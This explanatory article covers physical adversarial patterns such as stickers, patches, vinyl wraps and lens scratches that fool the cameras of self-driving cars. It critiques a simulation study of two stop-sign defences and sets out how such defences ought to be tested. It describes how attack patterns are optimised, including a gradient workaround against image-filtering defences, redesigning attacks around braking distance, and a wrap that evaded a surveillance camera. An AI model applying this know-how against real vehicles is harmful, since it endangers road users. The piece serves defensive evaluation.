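# Defending self-driving cars against disguised objects that fool their cameras: the methods and how they are tested

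## How a disguised object misleads a car that drives by camera

Software steers and brakes a self-driving car by interpreting data from its sensors. Most of these cars carry cameras, radar, and lidar, which measures distance by timing laser pulses. Only the camera registers print and colour well, so practically every design depends on it, and some use little else. A neural network interprets the camera's images. It is a program that learns from many example images instead of following written rules. Researchers have known for more than a decade that the right pattern can make such a network mislabel an image that no human would find difficult. If someone prints such a pattern on vinyl or paper and puts it on a road sign, a vehicle or the road surface, the error can affect the car's braking.

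### From the lens to the brakes

Suppose a car is approaching a stop sign at 50 km/h. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) reports that a camera in Tesla's system takes about 36 images a second. At that rate, the car moves roughly 40 centimetres between images, and its front camera records about a hundred over the last 40 metres before the sign.

In the older design, a chain of separate modules processes each image. The first is an object detector, a model that draws boxes around objects in the image and gives each box a label and a confidence, for instance "stop sign, 0.9". The software discards boxes whose confidence is below a set threshold. For signs, a classifier often then identifies the type of sign from the part of the image inside the box. A tracker links boxes across successive images, so that a hundred boxes around the same sign are treated as one sign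 at one place. Trackers commonly require a few detections in a row before they register an object, and drop it after several misses in a row. Another module predicts where other road users will be over the next few seconds. The planner uses these outputs to compute a path and a speed, and the controller converts the plan into commands for steering, throttle and brakes.

Nebot and Berrio Perez say this modular design is easy to debug because engineers can examine or replace one component at a time. But each module relies on the previous module's output, so errors pass from one module to the next. If the detector misses a stop sign, the planner has no reason to stop and the car won't brake for it, even if its brakes work perfectly. A late detection can do as much damage as a missed one, because the car has less distance left to stop.

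In the newer, end-to-end design, engineers train one model to turn sensor input into a planned path or control command. They measure the error in the final output and adjust the whole network to reduce it, including the layers that receive the pixels. Nebot and Berrio Perez report that Tesla replaced the entire chain from camera input to vehicle actuation with a single network in version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, released in 2024. Such a model may never mark the stop sign with a labeled box. Instead, the sign's pixels change numbers inside the network, and those numbers lower the planned speed. A pattern that pushes the same numbers the other way could weaken the braking without producing a wrong label for an engineer to find.

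An end-to-end system can still contain an explicit description of the scene. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to any stack that developers optimise as a learned whole for a driving action, trajectory or plan, expressly including systems that keep object lists or maps inside. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes such a design, in which training signals run through the whole model and the model also produces explicit objects and road layout. In the Mercedes-Benz CLA, NVIDIA uses an end-to-end stack for the core driving and runs a classical safety stack in parallel. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, an evaluator monitors confidence and hands over to the classical stack when confidence drops. This helps when the network is unsure, but a pattern that left the network wrong and confident would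 not trigger the switch.

A camera error matters less when another sensor can correct it. Lidar and radar both respond to a solid object in the lane, so a car that carries them can check whether the way is clear without relying on the camera. Sign reading is the main task that lacks such a check. In *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles*, Romano Martinez, Carter and colleagues (2025) write that obstacle detection and lane tracking can draw on several sensors, whereas sign recognition depends predominantly on the camera. Lidar may detect a sign's flat plate, and even the octagonal shape of a stop sign, but the digits on a speed limit sign are printed and have no depth for it to measure. Reading the colour of a traffic light also depends largely on the camera. A detailed map can partly compensate by storing the locations of permanent signs, but it doesn't help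 with temporary signs at roadworks.

A car that drives by cameras alone is more vulnerable, because it may also estimate distance from images. A single image does not determine how far away things are, so models that estimate depth from one camera rely on learned cues such as object outlines, shading and the way an object meets the ground (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026, *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*). Anyone who can disturb those cues can, in theory, change the car's estimate of the distance to another vehicle by several metres.

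### What counts as a camouflaged attack

A camouflaged attack is a physical pattern that is made to look like part of an ordinary object and causes a camera-based model to miss the object, mislabel it or misjudge its distance. The pattern must be in the scene before the camera takes its picture. To a person, it should look like stickers on a sign, artwork on a van or a repaired stretch of road.

The attacking pattern is usually printed on a patch, which is a bounded area. A naturalistic patch is designed to look like an ordinary picture or decoration. People can see either kind, and the disguise works as long as they think nothing of it. Some patterns avoid suspicion better than others. Romano Martinez and colleagues object that a driver may notice the stickers used in earlier studies and take over, at least in a car that still requires a driver's attention. In a car with no driver, only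 passers-by and road crews are left to notice them.

Much of the theory in this field concerns something different, faint noise that an attacker adds to the digital image. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, give the standard definition. If $x_0$ is the original image, the attacker may choose any altered image $\tilde{x}$ that satisfies

$$\|\tilde{x} - x_0\|_p \le \epsilon$$

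where the left side measures the size of the change and $\epsilon$ is a small budget. With $p = \infty$, the most common choice, no pixel value may move by more than $\epsilon$. On the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, a budget of 8 allows every pixel in the picture to shift by up to eight steps, which people rarely notice. To use such noise against a car, an attacker has to get into the data somewhere between the camera and the model. A patch breaks the rule in both directions: it leaves most of the image alone and changes a small region by as much as the printer's ink allows. A defence with a good record against faint noise therefore has everything still to prove against a patch.

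The definition also excludes attacks with light, such as projecting an image onto a surface, bouncing infrared light off a sign or aiming a laser at the camera. These are what He and colleagues class as active attacks, because a person or device must be emitting light when the car passes, whereas a printed pattern keeps working after the attacker leaves.

A third kind of attack tampers with the camera. Earlier researchers put translucent printed stickers on the lens. Later work by He and colleagues used a small scratch, which has no effect until a bright light, such as a headlamp, strikes it and throws a streak across the image. On nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings, the streaks made depth models place target vehicles up to 32% too close or 36% too far away. A scratched lens affects one car wherever it goes, while a patterned sign affects any passing car that uses a susceptible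 model and can't be found by inspecting the car.

The scratch also shows how closely an attack can resemble ordinary wear, since a mechanic would probably take it for a stone chip. Signs fade, rust, and collect snow and graffiti, and detectors miss some of them for those reasons alone. An attacker, however, tries many patterns and keeps the one that does the most harm, whereas weather damages a sign without regard to any model. A car that handles a thousand dirty signs may therefore still fail on one that an attacker has altered.

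A related attack uses readable text rather than a disguised object. Alvaro Cardenas, Cihang Xie and their co-workers showed that misleading text in a robot's surroundings can take over its decisions, as described in UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026). This attack targets systems that can read and follow language because it depends on the meaning of the words, whereas camouflage relies on shapes and colours that carry no message for a human reader.

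### Why a printed pattern keeps working as the car moves

Printing, distance, glare and motion blur would wipe out most faint digital noise, but a printed patch has two advantages on the road. First, because the patch may change its pixels by a large amount, its designer can use bold shapes and strong contrasts that remain visible after blur and cheap printing. Second, the patch is fixed to the object, so a sign and its patch grow together in the image as the car approaches and tilt together when the angle changes. The model responds to the relation between pattern and object, which changes far less than the raw pixels do.

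The designer can also prepare for varied conditions by judging a pattern on how well it works across a wide range of distances, angles and lighting. The resulting pattern is a compromise that may work adequately in most views without being perfect in any. That can be enough, because the attack only has to succeed in enough of the images taken over the stretch of road where the car must begin to brake.

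Tests confirm that disguised objects can mislead cameras, though the effect is somewhat weaker on the road than in the laboratory. In the best-known early result, from 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put small black-and-white stickers on a stop sign. According to *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020), the recognition model failed 100% of the time in the laboratory and 84.8% of the time with a camera on a moving vehicle. Later patterns have worked in more conditions. Examples cited by He and colleagues include printed patches on a vehicle that produced average depth errors above 6 metres in real driving video, and full-body textures that worked across vehicle types, viewpoints and weather, with errors beyond 10 metres.

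The sticker result is narrower than its fame suggests. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in a table of visual attacks in *Safety in Embodied AI*, list its target as a classifier, which labels a sign but does not have to find it in a street scene. Other researchers were attacking detectors in the same period. Jiajun Lu, Hussein Sibai and Evan Fabry published stop-sign patterns against them in 2017, and an attack named ShapeShifter followed in 2018. The sticker experiment used an ordinary car carrying a camera, so it did not test whether a self-driving car would brake. As late as 2020, *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* had found no such experiment on an automated car. After one wrong label, a self-driving car still processes many more images, and its tracker and planner also affect whether it stops. Romano Martinez and colleagues, who borrowed patterns from this early work,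 tested the effect on braking in a simulator, where the car drove past the altered sign.

### What the attacker is after, and what the attacker knows

A hiding attack makes the model miss a real object, and an appearing attack makes it report an object that is not there. UC Irvine (2025) announced that its researchers had done both to traffic sign recognition in vehicles, using multicoloured stickers. A car that misses a stop sign may enter a junction without slowing, while one that falsely detects a stop sign on an open road may brake hard in front of the vehicle behind. An attack can also cause misreading, where the model finds the sign but gives it the wrong label, such as a speed limit instead of "stop". Yan and Yin distinguish between targeted misreading attacks, which aim for one particular wrong label, and untargeted ones, which succeed with any wrong label. Untargeted attacks are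 generally easier to build.

Attackers also differ in what they know about the model. In a white-box attack, they have its internals and can compute how each change to the pattern would shift the output. In a black-box attack, they lack the internals but may still be able to submit images and observe the response, either as confidence scores or as only a label. They may also build the pattern on a substitute model they control and hope it works against the target. A pattern that succeeds against a model other than the one it was built on is said to transfer. Transfer happens because networks with similar training data and structure tend to pick up similar cues, and how often it happens varies greatly between pairs of models.

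Much of the practical risk depends on whether attacks transfer between networks, because car makers do not publish theirs. Yet 20 of the 29 visual attacks in Li and colleagues' table are white-box, as are eight of the 14 physical ones, including the sticker attack and ShapeShifter. These results show what an attacker who knows a particular model well can do to it, but they are weaker evidence of what someone without that knowledge could do to a car.

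### A Toyota in vinyl

A widely reported stunt in August 2026 tested transfer to a commercial camera outside the laboratory, though it was a surveillance camera and not part of a driving system. Bill Swearingen, a security researcher, covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in a computer-generated pattern and, with the video channel Donut Media, drove it past a Flock Safety camera at the Def Con hacking conference in Las Vegas. Flock's devices read licence plates and log passing vehicles. Swearingen told reporters that he had run about 31 million tests over the preceding year, and that his patterns defeated all 11 open-source detection algorithms he had tried, according to TechSpot.

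The first reports were favourable, saying that the camera recorded the car but apparently did not classify it as one. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* (2026) cautioned that this was a single test and that nobody outside the team had yet seen the video. A fuller account in September gave weaker results. Without the wrap, the camera's software identified the car as a vehicle with more than 90% confidence; Swearingen said it saves no photograph below 75%. With the whole body wrapped, the camera still detected the Yaris, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) reported that the camera failed to trigger only after the team had covered the windows as well.

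The pattern had beaten 11 known models, but it worked only partly on an unknown one, and it had to cover most of the car to do so. Carscoops attributed the camera's resilience to its use of other details, including the wheels and the car's heat. The pattern only had to lower one number from above 90 to below the threshold of 75, without making the software mistake the Yaris for something else. Object detectors in cars use the same kind of threshold. It is hard to say how far the comparison holds, because a roadside camera sees each passing car only briefly, while a car following the Yaris would film it continuously and might also track it with radar.

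The wrap is also a borderline case of camouflage. It passes as decoration, since people would clearly see a small Toyota in garish vinyl, but it would draw attention, and a police officer could easily identify the car in a car park.

### Where a defence can intervene

A defence can act at several places along the path from lens to brakes, and what it has to assume depends on the place.

The earliest point at which a defense can act is the image. Software can filter each picture before the model receives it, or find the suspicious area and blank it out. This works only if the software can measure some difference between the pattern and ordinary scenery, and if the real sign is still legible after cleaning. A patch designed to look natural is harder to distinguish from scenery, and one that covers half the sign may leave too little of it to read.

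Engineers can also change the model by training it on attacked images until the patterns no longer fool it. This defence relies on future attacks resembling the ones in the training set. An attacker who knows about the retraining can design a new pattern to fool the retrained model. This is called an adaptive attack, and attackers can try it against every other defence too.

A cross-check compares the model's output with a source that should agree with it, such as a second camera, a lidar, a map, or the previous few images. It is most useful when the two sources fail independently. Two cameras that feed the same network from nearly the same angle may well produce the same error, and often no other kind of sensor on the car can read the face of a sign.

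Memory helps when an attack works only part of the time. If the software detects the stop sign at one point in the approach and then loses it, it can keep the sign in memory and still stop the car. This doesn't work if the software never detects the sign. The software will also keep a false sign created by an appearing attack in memory, and the car may then stop unnecessarily.

Finally, automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes the car by itself when a collision is imminent, can run on radar or lidar without using the camera model's output. It protects against a truck hidden from the camera because the truck is a solid object in the car's path. It doesn't help when the car fails to read a stop sign, because the sign is at the side of the road and there is nothing ahead to brake for until cross traffic arrives.

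## Two defences for a disguised stop sign, tested in simulation

In February 2025, Romano Martinez and colleagues published tests of two cheap defences for disguised stop signs, the case where radar and lidar help least. One sets the braking force from the car's speed and its distance to the sign. The other adds a side camera that can trigger the brakes on its own. Neither defence cleans the image or changes the detector. The tests ran in CARLA, a driving simulator that renders what a car's camera would record and moves the car according to the car's commands. The tests were closed-loop, meaning that when the simulated car braked, its next camera image changed to match.

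### A stop ten metres too late

To disguise the sign, the researchers exported its surface image from the simulator, altered it in an image editor and loaded it back. They made five versions based on patterns from four earlier papers, including ShapeShifter and a paper by Eykholt and colleagues that used black-and-white stickers. The detector scored 75% on the plain sign and lower on all five altered versions. It scored lowest on a pattern from *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017), so the braking tests focused on that attack.

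In the main test, the car reaches 85 km/h while the sign is still out of range. It holds that speed until the detector reports a stop sign with enough confidence, then brakes at a constant rate. Positions along the road are in metres and decrease as the car drives. The sign is at -50.5.

| Run | Car stopped at | Relative to the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sign, no defence | -46.2 | 4.3 m before |
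| Altered sign, no defence | -60.8 | 10.3 m past |
| Altered sign, adjusted braking | -43.5 | 7.0 m before |
| Altered sign, side camera | -47.5 | 3.0 m before |
| CARLA's own autopilot | -44.5 | 6.0 m before |

So the car did detect the altered sign and brake, but too late. If both undefended runs had the same speed and braking, the 14.6 m between their stopping points is the extra distance the car covered before it started braking. At 23.6 m/s, that is a delay of about 0.6 seconds.

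### Braking by the height of a box

Adjusted braking has to know how far away the sign is, and it estimates this from a single image. A sign twice as far away looks half as tall, so if the software knows the sign's real height, the height of the detector's box gives the distance. The scale factor is the camera's focal length in pixels:

$$f = \frac{H_{image}}{2\tan(\mathrm{FOV}/2)}$$

Here $H_{image}$ is the height of the image in pixels and FOV is the camera's field of view, the angle it takes in. The distance is then

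$$d = \frac{H_{real}\, f}{h_{bbox}}$$

where $H_{real}$ is the real height of the sign and $h_{bbox}$ the height of the box in pixels. From the distance and the car's speed $v$, the software works out the steady deceleration that would bring the car to rest at the sign:

$$a = \frac{v^2}{2\,d_{stop}}$$

Finally it turns this into a brake command between 0 (no braking) and 1 (full braking):

$$b = \min\left(\frac{a}{a_{max}} M,\; 1\right)$$

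Romano Martinez and colleagues set $a_{max}$, the hardest braking a typical car can safely manage in ideal conditions, at 9.81 m/s². They set the multiplier $M$ between 0.6 and 1.

A car travelling at 85 km/h (23.6 m/s) that detects the sign 38 m away must decelerate at $23.6^2 / (2 \times 38)$, or about 7.3 m/s², to stop in that distance. With a multiplier of 1, the brake command is 7.3/9.81, or roughly 0.75. Braking this hard is well beyond what passengers would find comfortable, but it leaves a quarter of the pedal's range unused.

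With a multiplier of 0.6, the command drops to 0.45. If full braking produces 9.81 m/s², the car now slows at only 4.4 m/s² and would need 63 m to stop, 25 m more than it has. Recalculating with every new image removes most of this overshoot, because the command rises as the car approaches the sign too fast. But the command reaches 1 only about 5 m from the sign, with the car still doing 47 km/h, so the car passes the sign at about 29 km/h and stops about 3.4 m beyond it. A multiplier below 1 makes sense only if the brakes are stronger than the formula assumes, or if some other error has the opposite effect.

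One such error is easy to make in CARLA. The focal length formula uses the image's height, so it needs the vertical field of view. CARLA's *Sensors reference* defines the camera's "fov" setting as the horizontal field of view, and the sample code in *Bounding boxes* computes the focal length from the image's width. The default camera has a 90-degree field of view and produces images 800 pixels wide and 600 high, so its focal length is 400 pixels. Someone who combined the horizontal angle with the height would get 300 pixels. The software would then estimate a distance of 38 m as 28.5 m, command a deceleration of 9.8 m/s² and press the brake almost fully. The car would stop short, by 9.5 m if it held that first command.

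This mistake is on the safe side for the car, but might not be for a vehicle following it. A multiplier of 0.75 would cancel it exactly. The paper gives neither the camera settings nor the multiplier used, so it is impossible to tell whether the mistake happened here. With adjusted braking, the car stopped further from the altered sign than the undefended car did from the plain one, which is consistent with the mistake.

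### Seen late, or never seen

Adjusted braking can start only after the detector reports the sign, so it can help if the disguise delays detection but not if the disguise prevents it. A car braking at 9.81 m/s² from 85 km/h needs 28.4 m to stop, so no braking rule can stop it in time if the pattern hides the sign until the car is closer than that.

The older patterns mostly delayed detection. Lu and colleagues found it hard to make a detector miss a nearby stop sign. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023), by Wang, Luo and colleagues, examined how such attacks affect a whole car. They printed full-size signs carrying three earlier attacks, filmed them from 45 m down to 4 m, and measured how often four detectors found the sign in each stretch. They then used those detection rates to simulate a car with a tracker, a planner and brakes. The attacks hid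 the sign in 5% to 71% of the images, depending on the detector, yet at 25, 30 and 35 mph (40 to 56 km/h) the car never overran the stop line. In one case, the car needed about 15 m to stop from 30 mph, and the detector still found the attacked sign in 90% of images taken between 20 and 15 m away.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to concentrate on the sizes at which a sign appears between the point where the detector could first find it and the last point at which the car could still stop. The attacks did not need to hide the sign at closer range, because by then it was too late to brake. The violation rate rose by around 70 percentage points on average. One redesigned pattern made the car cross the stop line in all ten runs at 35 mph, where the original had failed every time.

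A patch of this type can also prevent braking altogether. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested one in CARLA on a car that begins to stop after detecting the sign three times in a short period, with two of those detections consecutive. At 40 km/h, the undefended car drove past the sign without braking in more than half the runs, even after the researchers weakened the patch by moving its brightness most of the way towards that of its surroundings. Calculating the braking force doesn't help in those runs, because the software never has a distance to use in the calculation.

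The detector can also find the sign and then lose it. On a private road, Wu and colleagues found that a printed patch had no effect between 20 and 12 m from the sign but hid it in 78% of images between 12 and 8 m and in all of them between 8 and 4 m. On such an approach, adjusted braking would start normally and then lose the box it measures from. In the worked example, the car would still be travelling at 48 km/h at 12 m from the sign. Romano Martinez and colleagues do not say whether their software would then hold the last brake command or release the pedal, and the difference matters a great deal.

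In *RACF* (Tsai, Rastgoftar and Hariri, 2026), when a patch covered 30% or 60% of a stop sign, the detector still found the sign often enough for a scale-model car to brake in time. At 90% or more, the car always braked too late or not at all. In the main trials, which used this near-total cover, the car made 5 of 30 stops without the defence and 24 of 30 with software that corrects the distance when the camera and a lidar disagree. Adjusted braking has no second source of distance like the lidar. However, a patch that covers 90% of a stop sign is easy to notice, and a road crew might well replace the sign.

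### How far to trust the box

Because the distance formula divides by the box's height, a box that is too short makes the sign seem too far away, and the car brakes too gently. For ten further runs in three of CARLA's towns, Romano Martinez and colleagues list how far the car was from the sign when it began to brake. The six different distances listed each equal about 1,330.2 divided by a whole number: 34, 35, 37, 38, 40 or 52. The distance formula gives such values when boxes are a whole number of pixels tall, so these figures are very probably the car's own estimates, not positions taken from the simulator. They also imply that rounding to a whole pixel does little harm, since the box is 35 pixels tall at 38 m, and one pixel more or less changes the distance by only about 1.1 m.

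A default CARLA camera would do much worse. At 38 m, a standard 30-inch sign would be about 8 pixels tall in its image, and measuring the sign one pixel too short would add more than 5 m to the distance estimate.

An attack on the box could produce larger errors. In *ShrinkBox* (2025), researchers tampered with a detector's training examples so that it would draw boxes too small. People found it difficult to tell a box that had lost 34% of its area from a correct one, yet the estimated distance to an object was off by almost 8 m. The box-height formula is about as sensitive. If such a box shrank evenly, it would be 19% shorter, and a sign at 38 m would seem to be 47 m away. A car that calculated its braking only once would overrun by 9 m, but one that recalculated with each image would overrun by less than a metre, because the error is a fixed share of the distance and shrinks as the car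 approaches.

The attacker in *ShrinkBox* needed access to the training data, and a printed pattern may not be able to shrink a box as precisely. Romano Martinez and colleagues report how strongly the detector responded to the altered signs but not how well its boxes fitted them, so their test assumes that the boxes are accurate. A false distance would also be hard to notice, because the detector would still detect a stop sign with high confidence.

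### A side camera sees the same print

The car brakes fully as soon as the side camera detects the sign. The researchers describe this camera as a backup for a front camera that an attacker has compromised. A backup makes sense when the fault is in the front camera itself, such as a scratched lens, but a printed pattern is on the sign, so both cameras photograph it.

The front and side cameras also have very similar views of the sign. The car needs at least 28.4 m to stop and stopped 3.0 m before the sign, so it must have begun braking at least 31 m away. The sign stood 3.9 m to the side of the car's line of travel, which is only six or seven degrees off straight ahead at distances of 31 to 38 m. A camera mounted a metre to the side of the front one would see the sign from an angle less than two degrees different. The side camera must have pointed largely forwards, because one pointing straight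 out of the car's side would not see the sign until the car drew level with it.

Attackers routinely design patterns to work over a far wider range of angles than that. The second camera might still do better for other reasons, such as a sharper lens, a different detector or a lower confidence threshold. Romano Martinez and colleagues do not say which detector each camera fed or when each camera first detected the altered sign. Both cameras may have detected it at the same moment, and the car may have stopped in time only because the side camera's rule is to brake fully.

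### Separating the defence from the brakes

The same doubt applies to adjusted braking. The undefended car braked at a constant rate that the paper does not state, while both defended cars followed a different braking rule. If the constant rate was gentle, a car that braked harder might have stopped before the altered sign without a distance estimate or a second camera. One more run with the altered sign, no defence and full braking would have settled this.

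In further runs at 35 mph, Wang and colleagues found that an older attack caused some violations when the car braked at 3.4 m/s² but none when it braked at 6.0 m/s². Their redesigned attack still succeeded in at least 90% of runs at either rate. Harder braking can therefore defend against a pattern that only delays detection, but an attacker who plans around braking distance can overcome it.

The ten further runs, with both defences switched on, raise more questions. The last column of the table below gives the distance a car would cover if it slowed evenly from 85 km/h to a stop in the reported time.

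| Town and sign position | Braking began, plain sign | Braking began, altered sign | Time to stop, altered sign | Distance covered from 85 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town07, standard | 39.12 m | 38.01 m | 2.70 s | 31.9 m |
| Town03, far from road | 35.95 m | 25.58 m | 2.55 s | 30.1 m |
| Town03, near road | 33.26 m | 35.01 m | 2.75 s | 32.5 m |
| Town10, far from road | 39.12 m | 35.01 m | 2.70 s | 31.9 m |
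| Town10, near road | 39.12 m | 35.01 m | 2.70 s | 31.9 m |

The stopping times are almost the same in every row, which adjusted braking should not produce. A car that spreads its braking over the available distance would take 3.2 seconds to stop from 38 m and 2.2 seconds from 25.6 m. Times near 2.7 seconds in both cases suggest that the car braked hard at a fixed rate of around 9 m/s². The side camera's full-braking rule probably took over. If so, these runs mainly test full braking and provide little evidence about the four formulas.

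The braking figures for the Town03 run with the sign far from the road are inconsistent if the car started at 85 km/h. Braking began 25.58 m from the altered sign, but a car slowing evenly from that speed to a stop in 2.55 seconds travels about 30 m, which would put it 4 or 5 m past the sign. Romano Martinez and colleagues count the run as a success. They do not give the speed for these runs, and a starting speed of 72 km/h would make the numbers agree. Another possible explanation is that the distance to the sign was underestimated, for example because of a mistaken focal length. They report where the car stopped in the main test but not in these runs, so it is unclear whether it stopped before the sign.

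The altered sign's effect also varies more than the main result suggests. In the main test, the disguise moved the undefended car's stopping point by 14.6 m. With both defences on, braking in Town07 began only 1.1 m later for the altered sign, a difference of one pixel in the box. In Town03, with the sign near the road, the car began braking earlier for the altered sign than for the plain one. That may be chance, but the paper does not give the number of runs behind each figure, so readers cannot judge how much the results vary between runs.

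The test speed of 85 km/h favoured the attack. A car at 50 km/h needs only about a third of the stopping distance. Even if it detected the sign at 25.58 m, the latest detection in the table, it could stop in time by braking at a moderate 3.8 m/s². At the speeds common on roads with stop signs, this disguise might have caused no violations, as Wang and colleagues found for the earlier attacks they tested.

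### Stronger attackers, false stops and onlookers

The researchers adapted the patterns by hand from papers about other models rather than building them against the detector used in CARLA. This makes the simulation a test of transfer, and probably a mild one, because Lu and colleagues had already found that their patterns, built on the detector Faster R-CNN, transferred only weakly to another detector, YOLO.

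The simulation favoured the patterns because their textures were loaded straight into CARLA without being printed. Lu and colleagues designed three signs that reliably fooled Faster R-CNN when pasted into video. After printing, two of them worked only occasionally, and only the most extreme one was effective on a real sign.

Romano Martinez and colleagues also did not test either defence against an adaptive attack. An attacker who knew about adjusted braking would try to hide the sign until the car was within 28 m, or to make the box too short. One who knew about the side camera would include its view when designing the pattern. Wu and colleagues, whose defence generates a fresh set of detectors for every image, did run such a test. They rebuilt their patch with knowledge of the whole method except the random numbers it draws, and the patch's success rate rose from 19.5% of images to at most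 25.7%.

The tests also leave out false braking. The rule brakes fully when either camera reports a stop sign, even a false one, so a second camera can add unnecessary stops but cannot prevent any. All ten further runs had a real stop sign. None took the car along a road where it had no reason to stop, past red advertisements or a stop sign meant for a side street. An attacker could also cause such stops on purpose. In *Dynamic Deception* (2026), researchers dressed simulated pedestrians in CARLA in patterned T-shirts intended to make a car's detector read them as stop signs. If a shirt fooled a car using the side camera rule, the car would brake fully in traffic.

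There was no plain sticker for comparison either. *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection* (D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes two of the same researchers, later compared printed naturalistic patches with plain white and black squares on a stop sign in front of a scale-model car. At 30 cm, the large patches cut the detector's confidence by 0.32 to 0.36, from 0.78. At 90 cm they had almost no effect. The plain squares sometimes lowered confidence as much as the designed patches, and at 60 cm a large black square lowered it more than any of them. Some of the loss therefore came from covering part of the sign, and the same could be true of the altered signs in CARLA. The car and the sign stood still during these measurements, and the team left braking tests for later.

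Romano Martinez and colleagues also report no test with human viewers, so it is untested whether the altered signs count as camouflage. They took their patterns from the same literature whose stickers they call too noticeable. The pattern that Lu and colleagues got to work when printed also changed the sign's appearance the most.

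## What a test must show before a defence counts as working

The tests by Romano Martinez and colleagues left out adaptive attackers, false stops and printed patterns. Such gaps are common in this research, and any one can make a weak defence look strong.

### An attacker who knows the defence

A car maker can't count on keeping a defence secret, because anyone can buy the car, film its reactions and try patterns until one works. A test should therefore include an adaptive attack, which is one designed to defeat the specific defence being tested. Research on image classifiers shows that results can be misleading when this attack is weak or missing.

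An attacker with access to a model usually builds a pattern by following the gradient, which measures how much a small change to each pixel would increase the model's error. They change all the pixels slightly to increase the error, recompute the gradient and repeat, often hundreds of times. Some defences make the gradient useless, for example by rounding pixel values so that a tiny change has no effect. The defence then seems to work because the search stalls, but the harmful patterns still exist and the attacker needs only another way to find them.

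In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on obscured gradients, and the researchers broke six of these completely and one partly. In four cases, the defended model's accuracy on attacked images fell to 0%.

One of their methods applies directly to software that filters a car's camera images. Suppose a filter $g$ cleans the image $x$ before the model $f$ receives it, so that the defended system computes $f(g(x))$. The filter may have no usable gradient, but a good filter leaves most images nearly unchanged, so $g(x) \approx x$. The attacker runs the real filter on the current image $\hat{x}$ and then computes the gradient as if the filter had done nothing:

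$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

Each step of the attack is slightly wrong, but over many steps the errors matter little. If a defence instead changes the image at random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws and follows the average.

Athalye and colleagues also list warning signs that a defence merely blocks the search for harmful images. For instance, random guessing may find harmful images that the gradient method misses, or the attack may not improve when the attacker is allowed larger changes. A simple way to run the second check on road signs is to let the patch grow until it covers the whole sign. An attacker could then paint the sign grey, so if the tester's attack still fails, the attack is probably at fault.

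By 2020 nearly every new defence came with an adaptive test, but the tests were often poor. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all thirteen defences they examined from leading conferences, using simpler attacks than those in the original papers. Many of the original teams had reused an attack that beat an earlier defence, without working out what to change. A claim that a defence survived adaptive attacks is therefore weak evidence unless the paper explains how the attacks target that defence and how hard the researchers tried to break it.

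The same problem affects defences against patches. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks can substantially bypass existing defences, though a few resist them fairly well.

Tramèr and colleagues argued that nobody could automate adaptive testing, because every defence needs its own attack. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) have since built *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark that measures whether language models can break such defences unaided. If models become good at this, researchers will have little reason to skip a proper adaptive test, and attackers will also find it easier to carry out adaptive attacks.

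One objection is that these results assume an attacker who knows everything about the model, and few people who put printed patterns beside a road would. A defence that fails against such an attacker may still stop a transfer attack, in which the pattern is built on a substitute model. That is a reasonable but weaker claim, and its test should use the best transfer attack available. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), which presents a detector for disturbed camera images, gives another reason for leaving out adaptive attackers, which is that beating the detector would take very precise sound waves or electromagnetic signals. That reason has some force for those attacks but none for a printed pattern, which an attacker can cheaply revise and print again.

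### A plain sign for comparison

Before testing a defence, researchers need to show that the attack does harm without it. To do this, they need to measure how often the same detector misses attacked signs and plain ones, because it may miss some signs even without an attack.

Among the older attacks that Wang and colleagues tested, the highest success rate was 71.2%, for a pattern called RP2 against the detector YOLO v2. This is an average over nine distance bands between 4 and 45 m, but YOLO v2 never detected even the plain sign in the five bands beyond 20 m. Scored the same way, a plain sign would have a "success rate" of 66.4%.

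The difference between the attacked and plain signs almost disappears between 5 and 20 m, where it matters most. At that range, the detector missed the attacked sign in 33.1% of images and the plain one in 32.5%, so it is unsurprising that the attack caused no violations. The redesigned version raised the figure to 84.6%. A defence that cut the original attack's success rate from 71% to 66% would have removed its entire effect. If the defence had been tested only between 5 and 20 m, there would have been almost no effect to remove.

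Even a pattern with a good published record can fail on a slightly different model, and any defence tested against it there would look excellent. Wang and colleagues printed a sign design supplied by its creators and tested it on their own copy of Faster R-CNN, the type of detector it was meant for. The design hid the sign in about 47% of images between 40 and 45 m and in none at closer range. They suspect that the two copies were trained differently.

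The comparison should also include a meaningless patch of the same size, like the plain squares that D'Urso and colleagues used. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a patch of random noise on a simulated road. The car drove past the noise but stopped for the designed patch.

### From a fooled image to a car that fails to stop

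Many researchers test a defence by running a model over recorded images and counting its mistakes. The recording stays the same whatever the model does, so only a closed-loop test can show whether a car would have braked in time.

Wong and colleagues ran closed-loop tests on three complete driving programs from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition held in the CARLA simulator. They knew the internals of each program's neural network but assumed no access to the rest of its software. Patches designed to make the car stop worked against all three programs. The team also designed patches to steer the car into the opposite lane or make it miss a turn. Against two of the programs, TCP and NEAT, these patches changed the path the network predicted, but the car kept to its lane.

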